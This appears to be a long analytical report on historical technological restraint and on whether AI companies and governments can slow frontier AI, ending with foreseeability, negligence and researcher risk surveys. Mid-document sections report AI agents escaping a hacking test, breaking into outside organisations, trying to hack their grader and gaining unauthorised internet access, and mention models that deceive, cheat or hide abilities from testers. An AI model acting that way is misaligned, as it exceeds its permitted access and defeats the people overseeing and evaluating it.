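Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The US government used to class strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government hold spare keys. Hardly anyone bought it, and the researcher Matt Blaze soon showed how users could bypass the spare-key system. The government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000.

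Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years. The export limits lasted longer, but the main point is right. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption immediately, and any competent programmer could supply it. Officials had no practical way to check who was using it. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan.

To comply with export limits, American companies built deliberately weak encryption into software they sold overseas. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

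### Cloning, gene editing and mirror life

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. That year the member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, declared that nobody should use cloning to produce a human being. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, so cloning a human is probably feasible, but nobody has credibly claimed to have done it. No international body inspects clinics. People seem to have held back because they find human cloning morally disgusting, because it would endanger mother and child, and because few people would gain much from it.

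Restraint has been weaker with heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo, egg or sperm in a way the resulting child can pass on. The Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015) reported that the panel feared eugenics, though it also thought gene editing one of the most promising areas of science. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019), by scientists including Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of the editing method, called for a worldwide halt to clinical use, but no treaty followed. Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials of heritable editing since 2015, but a start-up called Preventive raised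 about $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

Mirror life would be a more dangerous invention. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things overwhelmingly use only one. A bacterium made entirely of the opposite forms might evade immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators, and spread through people, animals and crops. Nobody has made one, and Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, reports estimates that making one would take another 10 to 30 years.

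In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should try to create mirror life. Some of them, including the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, were giving up their own hopes of helping to create it (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). The US National Science Foundation had funded work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019. Several American funders have since refused to pay for such research, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but no binding one exists (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

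For now, everyone has to trust what scientists and funders say. In July 2026, Ireland knew of no group actively trying to make a mirror organism. That same month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Researchers also keep making useful parts, such as enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. At the US National Academies, experts discussed whether research should stop short of making a mirror ribosome, which would build a mirror cell's proteins. Others want one because it would make certain drugs easier to produce.

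Giving up mirror bacteria has been fairly easy because, as Cuéllar and colleagues point out, chemists can already make mirror molecules without them. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether people would give up a technology they badly wanted. But scientists did act on the danger at least a decade early, and the people best placed to build the bacteria led the effort to prevent their creation.

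### Paying for an alternative

Governments can also shift which technology people use by making an alternative cheaper. Under a German law of 2000, owners of new solar panels received about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity, and other customers paid for it. The resulting demand gave manufacturers a reason to expand, as did Chinese state support for factories. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from large new solar farms fell from about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4 cents in 2024, while the cost from onshore wind fell from 11 cents to 3.

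The subsidies mattered because few private investors would pay for all the production needed to bring a new technology's cost down to that of the old one. Suppose the new technology costs four times as much, and its cost falls by 20% whenever total production doubles. After *n* doublings it costs 4 × 0.8^*n* times as much as the old one, so the two cost the same after about 6.2 doublings, when total production is about 74 times what it was at the start. A government can pay for that production, and afterwards the new technology can compete without subsidies.

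Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how nuclear power was getting cheaper until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply and safely.

Drago takes renewable energy as the model for AI that keeps people in work. He slightly overstates its success, saying renewables produce close to half of all electricity. The think tank Ember put their share at 32% in 2024, when the world also burned a record amount of coal. Subsidies created a strong competitor to fossil fuels but didn't eliminate them. Likewise, a safer kind of AI might flourish while companies kept building the dangerous kind.

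In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and his fellow economist Simon Johnson argue that the direction of technical change depends on who has the power to choose it and what they think technology is for. One of their examples is American tax policy, which taxes employment at more than 25% and the use of equipment or software at less than 5%. At rates of 25% and 5%, a company saves money by replacing a worker with a machine that costs up to 19% more before tax. Equal taxes would end this bias towards automation, but they would not save a job that a machine can do for a tenth of the wage, so this kind of steering works best while people and machines cost about the same.

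*Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank IFP, gives nuclear fission, spaceflight and mRNA as further examples of technologies whose course the United States has changed. In all three cases, the United States did so largely by speeding up development, which does not require agreement from rivals.

### What the historical record leaves out

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. As Maas says, many of the cases need more research. For example, *Paths Untaken* credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but American planes stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam and Laos in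 1972, before the 1977 treaty banning such warfare.

AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. It looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations, which AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

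- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could offset global warming for $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has blocked most of the necessary research.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries forgo billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by rejecting it, since other fuels pollute the air.
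- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. Ethics boards rarely allow it.

AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. It also notes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusing. Its main doubt is whether those who could have developed the technologies had much to gain themselves. A vaccine that arrives a month early, for example, benefits the public far more than the manufacturer. Geoengineering is a better test of restraint because a large country could gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from it, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), although those gains would come slowly.

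Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, perhaps in closed archives, and people looking back tend to assume the technologies would never have worked. That makes restraint look rarer than it was. But Maas and AI Impacts were looking for restraint, and an inventor who dropped an idea because it cost too much can look like one who dropped it on principle, which makes restraint look more common.

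Restraint that has lasted so far may still fail. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 29 years since Dolly the sheep was announced. If there were a 3% chance each year that someone would, 29 years without a case would be unsurprising (a 41% chance), but the chance of another 50 would be only 22%. The record for mirror life covers just two years.

### What made restraint succeed, and how AI compares

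Four conditions explain most of the difference between the successes and the failures: whether there is a close substitute, how much and how soon anyone would gain by going ahead, whether outsiders can see what is happening, and how many suppliers there are.

| Technology | Close substitute | Gain from going ahead | Visible to outsiders | Suppliers | Has restraint lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
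| CFCs | Yes | Small | Yes, in the air | Few | Yes, despite a breach |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Disputed | Hardly | Many laboratories | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some | Large and fast | Mostly | Few | Against spread, not invention |
| Strong encryption | No | Large and fast | No | Anyone with a computer | No |
| Human cloning | Other fertility treatment | Small and slow | Hardly | Many clinics | So far |
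| Mirror life | Chemical synthesis | Small, on most accounts | Hardly | Few | So far |
| Frontier AI | For some uses | Large and fast | Partly | Few for chips, many for copies | |

AI has few good substitutes. A hospital that wants software to read scans doesn't need a general system, but a government that wants the most capable AI in the world has no alternative to it.

The expected gain is also very large. In 2023 AI Impacts could point out that the world had passed up technologies worth more than the roughly $100 billion a year then going into AI. But in February 2026 four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, were planning to spend around $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres. These sums reflect investors' hopes rather than what AI will deliver, but those hopes make restraint difficult.

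AI development is only partly visible to outsiders. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and in November 2025 the research group Epoch AI began tracking them with satellite images and building permits. It is harder to tell what a data centre is being used for. AI Impacts warned that a building where a company trains an AI may look just like one where it updates a search engine. Smaller training runs can go entirely unnoticed. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American rivals in January 2025, reported using only about 2,000 chips for the main training run of the model R1 was built on.

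AI would be easiest to restrain through its supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Some chips would still evade controls. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Trained models are also hard to contain because they are files, which are easy to copy. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models anyone can download were only about three months behind the best.

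Training advanced AI, like building nuclear weapons, takes rare equipment and large sites. Once a developer publishes a model, however, people can copy it as they can encryption software. Governments therefore have a much better chance of holding back a dangerous capability if they act before anyone trains a model that has it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that regulation can prevent an innovation much more easily than it can stop one from spreading. Governments may also need to do better than they have with nuclear weapons, which nine countries now possess. A single uncontrollable AI system could endanger everyone, and limiting the number of builders to nine would not protect against that.

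### Did every success lack a decisive advantage?

Determinists such as Barnett and colleagues can explain most of these successes by saying that the technology gave nobody a decisive advantage. CFCs had good replacements, cloning would take generations to yield benefits, and mirror bacteria have few uses. This explanation fits the table well, but biological and nuclear weapons are better tests of it because some governments thought they would be decisive.

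The United States and the Soviet Union had similar options on biological weapons and chose differently. Both had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. The United States ended its biological weapons programme, while the Soviet Union built the largest in history, partly because Soviet officials didn't believe that the Americans had stopped. The weapons' capabilities alone don't explain either choice, and the Soviet programme brought no obvious benefit in the Cold War. A determinist can fairly reply that there is room for choice and error whenever a technology's advantage is doubtful. If so, leaders' beliefs about a technology matter a great deal until its value is clear, and the value of the most advanced AI isn't clear yet.

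Determinists are half right about nuclear weapons, which did offer an overwhelming advantage. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, and no treaty has led any of the leading military powers to disarm. But dozens of other states that had the ability to build nuclear weapons, or could have acquired it, did not build them. Japan, West Germany and South Korea had American protection as a substitute, but politicians created that substitute by negotiating alliances and stationing troops abroad. Sweden had no such alliance and still gave up its programme. How much a country gains from a weapon depends partly on what other countries offer it or threaten it with.

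The nuclear record suggests that states behind in developing a dangerous technology may accept protection or a share of the benefits instead of acquiring it, while the leaders will not give up a technology they expect to be decisive. That is discouraging if the danger comes from the leaders. But a nuclear weapon stays under its owner's control, and a more capable AI might not. If the leaders came to believe they could not control such an AI, they would have no more reason to build it than to release a mirror bacterium, which would infect their own citizens too.

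## Whether companies and governments can slow AI

A few American companies lead in AI, and in 2026 their heads began to say that the industry should slow down. The companies delayed some of their own work, while the US and Chinese governments showed much less interest in a slowdown. These events are the best evidence so far on who could slow AI and how.

### Who has control now

Nobody has authority over AI development as a whole. An American frontier company decides for itself what to train, when to release it and how much to use it in its own research. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their test results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. Those laws don't require developers to hold back. In early December the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in Congress that would let the federal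 government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

Governments already have some blunt powers over AI companies. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. No company could impose such an order on a rival. But the order only restricted who could use those models and did not limit what Anthropic could train next.

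### How each way of slowing down would work

A company can slow down by itself, but the effect depends on what it delays. If it holds back a finished model, the public is safer for a while, but its researchers can still use that model to build the next one. Postponing a training run, or keeping a new model out of research, slows the growth of capabilities more directly. A company can do this without permission and reverse it at any time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally. Firstpost quoted Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as doubting that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

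Companies could instead agree on common standards, so that nobody loses ground by being careful. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two would lower its perplexity to 2.

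Such an agreement needs a measure that outsiders can check, and perplexity isn't one yet. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. To allow such checks, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company with much the same access as an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes have. In principle, they could tell rivals whether the company was keeping its word without revealing its trade secrets.

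A law would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. Amodei proposes that public agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models and have the power to block their training or use. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

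A fixed waiting period has little effect on slow research and a large effect on fast research. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, and each model speeds up research so much that the next takes half as long. Ten models in a row would take 12 months. With a 14-day wait between models they would take about 16 months, and with a 90-day wait about 39. By the end, almost all of that time would be waiting. (The company could carry on working with its older models in the meantime, so the true delay would be shorter.)

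Governments can also limit the supply of chips. That would slow progress without stopping it, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they have. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest models was growing roughly fourfold a year, and that better methods were roughly tripling what developers could do with it each year. At those rates, the combined gain is twelvefold a year. If governments froze computing power and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress that would have taken five years would take a little over 11. The delay could be shorter if AI does some of the research, or longer if researchers lack chips for experiments.

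The most ambitious option is an agreement between governments that each can verify. Amodei has described four possible agreements, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists from the most feasible to the least:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body.
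3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause.

He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify than a missile count. Inspectors can test a finished model from outside, but to enforce the limit they would have to know which systems a laboratory had used to build which others.

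### How Amodei changed his mind

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democratic world stopped, and he saw no way to convince them otherwise. His position is close to the determinism of Barnett and colleagues, although his own decisions help set the pace of AI development.

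By June, Amodei wanted mandatory testing and thought the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet.

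Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

That explains what people would do with the time, but it doesn't answer his January objection that authoritarian countries would carry on. He seems to have decided that the American lead is large enough to allow a modest slowdown. But in November Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

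Altman, Hassabis and Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, backed the September essay within days. Business Standard reported that Altman also promised to let in independent evaluators. Hassabis linked the essay to his own plan for an industry body that would test models and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

Some of them were already moving this way, under pressure from resignations and a petition by AI company employees. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a 6 September post in which Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. At a staff meeting, Altman had also raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui,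 2026).

### What the companies did

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work over the summer. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. It then suspended its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

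On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During that pause it also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September). OpenAI confirms in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

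Unlike these earlier delays, the one Anthropic announced on 30 November did not follow an accident or a worrying test. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also trial a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic made these commitments unilaterally, nine months after Kaplan had argued against doing so.

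It is hard to say how much these delays hurt the companies. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Neither company gave a figure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

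The delays don't show that AI as a whole is advancing more slowly. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic now lost six weeks of progress every year to delays, it would still advance at about 1.8 times its old speed. The real loss is probably smaller, because a company can improve its existing models while it waits to train a new one.

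The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slowdown. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay, but on 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

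None of this breaks the promise Altman made in September, when he wrote that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would continue to be rapid, only slower than it could otherwise be (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). But nobody outside a company knows how fast it could otherwise have gone. Without an agreed measure or an inspector, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding back or going as fast as it can.

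### What only governments can do

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

The United States and China have each accepted some measures. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other, and a White House accord that recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't slow AI development. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

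The companies also face an antitrust problem that they cannot solve themselves. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Customers usually suffer when competitors agree to produce less, and a court may struggle to tell an agreement made for safety from a cartel.

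Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman says companies can begin without one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes the waiver because it would let "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules for everyone. A law would partly avoid this objection, since legislators would write the rules and other companies could argue against them in public.

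Only governments can restrict chip exports, make a treaty with China or compel an unwilling company to cooperate. Companies influence these decisions by lobbying, and they don't all want the same thing. In June OpenAI proposed that Congress turn recent and pending state AI laws into federal law and then prevent states from regulating further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei now argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

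### Sincere, self-interested or too little?

Amodei may have changed his mind because the evidence changed. He was already interested in regulation in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing. The July incidents were new evidence, and they involved real break-ins. Anthropic has since accepted delays and brought in outside evaluators.

Others see calls for a slowdown as a business strategy. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Fudan University, 2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that expensive rules would shut out new companies, and that an agreed pace would let existing ones spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them.

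The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the published rates that the old American railways lobbied for so that none could secretly undercut the others. The comparison is good, but it also shows why evaluators might work, since rivals who agree to be careful need to catch cheats just as much as rivals who agree to keep prices high. A safety law could reduce the danger of a cartel by applying only to the largest training runs and leaving companies to compete on price.

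A slowdown could make the world safer even if it benefits Anthropic. The companies' motives matter more for predicting what they will do next. A company that slows down out of fear may keep doing so when it becomes more expensive, whereas one that slows down for profit will speed up again once slowing down is no longer profitable. Six weeks is too short to tell which motive a company has.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the companies are doing far too little. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. He adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part,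 which would show how much Amodei opposes a pause because of China and how much because he wants the benefits of AI soon.

### Would China simply continue?

People who argue that China would keep advancing AI during an American pause claim both that Chinese developers would not slow down just because American ones did and that the world would be worse off if China led. If both are true, a long American pause could make things worse, because the most advanced AI would then come from Chinese developers, under a government that is less accountable to its people than the American one.

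How soon that would happen depends on the American lead. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, a complete American halt would erase it in nine months. If American developers instead slowed by a fifth, the lead would shrink by about two and a half months a year and last nearly four years. So the argument is much stronger against a halt by one country than against a modest slowdown.

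The lead could last longer than this, because Chinese developers do not advance independently of American ones. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models, and if they depend on copying American models, they would slow down when the Americans did. Chip controls would also hold them back, and Amodei supports three bills to tighten those controls. But if MacAskill is right that self-improving AI could make even a small lead decisive, each month that a leader gave up would matter more.

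Chip controls also make a treaty harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while denying it the best chips. The Global Times's reaction shows how that can look to China. A Chinese official who thinks the slowdown is a plan to keep China behind has little reason to join it, even if he fears AI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown is possible in theory, but called the coordination it would require "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

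She may be right that China would never agree, but negotiations have barely begun, and neither government has publicly offered the other a verified limit on frontier training. A serious test would be for the United States to offer to slow down too, and to let China buy more chips if inspectors from both countries could check how each side was using its chips.

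## What can be foreseen, and what risks may be imposed on others

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he pointed to events of that summer. Anyone who thinks AI companies should have slowed down sooner has to say what their leaders could have known before then, and how much they needed to know.

### How much a person has to foresee

Few people think that someone must foresee the exact outcome to be responsible for it, because that would excuse almost every careless accident. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the explosion badly burned one of them. In 1963 the House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but it ruled for the boy because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child.

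Foreseeing the kind of harm was therefore enough. But if "AI might do some damage" counts as a kind, any harm from AI is foreseeable. The description should at least be specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, a developer who knows that a model may behave well only during tests can look for signs of deception, and a minister who knows that automated police could serve a dictator can limit whose orders the police accept.

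People can also be at fault for failing to find out, which philosophers call culpable ignorance. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that it is seaworthy, but he thinks of all the voyages it has survived, skips the inspection and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. When the ship sinks, Clifford held, the owner is guilty of the deaths, and he would have been no less guilty if it had arrived.

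The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think such guilt is rarer than it seems. On their view, the shipowner is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for skipping the inspection, and he may not have realised that skipping it was wrong. Blame has to start with someone knowingly doing wrong, which people seldom do. Most of their critics reply that not caring enough to check is a fault in itself, whether or not the person notices it.

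AI developers can't easily use this defence, because they have written down what they don't know. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström, a mathematician, compares this with a Manhattan Project report in which physicists thought a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable". That report is dated 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, so it doesn't show what the project's leaders had read before the test. The GPT-4 report is a better example, but scientists often end papers with such sentences, and a company that writes one and then does the research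 has done nothing wrong.

Häggström points out that testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, that a capable model may hide its abilities from them, and that a model skilled at manipulation could influence their judgment. A company might therefore run every known test and still not know whether its model is safe. It would not be to blame for its ignorance, but it would be aware of it and could still decide not to go ahead.

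### The negligence formula

The American judge Learned Hand put the trade-off between risk and precaution into a formula in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of preventing it (*B*). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

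Suppose an unattended barge has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million in damage, and an attendant would prevent this. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the owner should hire an attendant who costs $30,000 a year but not one who costs $70,000. If the attendant would reduce the chance only to 3%, the benefit falls to $20,000 a year, and the owner doesn't need to hire even the cheaper one.

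The formula gives strange results when the loss is enormous. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Under the formula, a developer would have to accept a delay costing $10 billion if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in eight million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, or tell whether a particular delay would change it.

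Counting future people makes this problem worse. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. With that many lives at stake, the delay would be worth it even if it reduced the chance of humanity's doom by only one in ten trillion. Almost any precaution passes such a test, including precautions that conflict, since someone could claim that the delay itself has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of dooming humanity. Häggström therefore does not base his case on tiny probabilities of vast losses.

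The formula is more useful when the risk isn't tiny and the loss has a limit. Decision-makers then only need to know whether the probability is above a threshold. If a precaution costing $5 billion would remove the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the threshold is 0.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should both want to pay.

### What researchers and company leaders believe

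*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, is the newest large survey to ask AI researchers about catastrophe. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

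The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the previous year's survey. The researchers disagreed widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers in the newer survey were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher.

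Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply to the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people, or about 760, put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is lower, only 4% of the researchers invited put it that high. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. So the survey cannot establish what most AI researchers believe. But a reasonable person would take a risk into account if 760 published researchers put it at 10% or more, even if most researchers disagreed.

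The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't give a probability of dystopia. Other answers in the survey are more relevant. Around 70% of the researchers thought authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about as many said the same of rising inequality, but only 46% did for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Researchers seem much calmer when asked a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 of them in mid-2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. 87% thought that, overall, AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the answers analysed came from about 4% of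 those invited. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future.

Both surveys predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. In a later study by MIT researchers, which finished in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study's definition of catastrophe included losses of $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause. The centralisation of power was one of the risks that stayed above 10% even with affordable precautions. Cybernews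 polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of them found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

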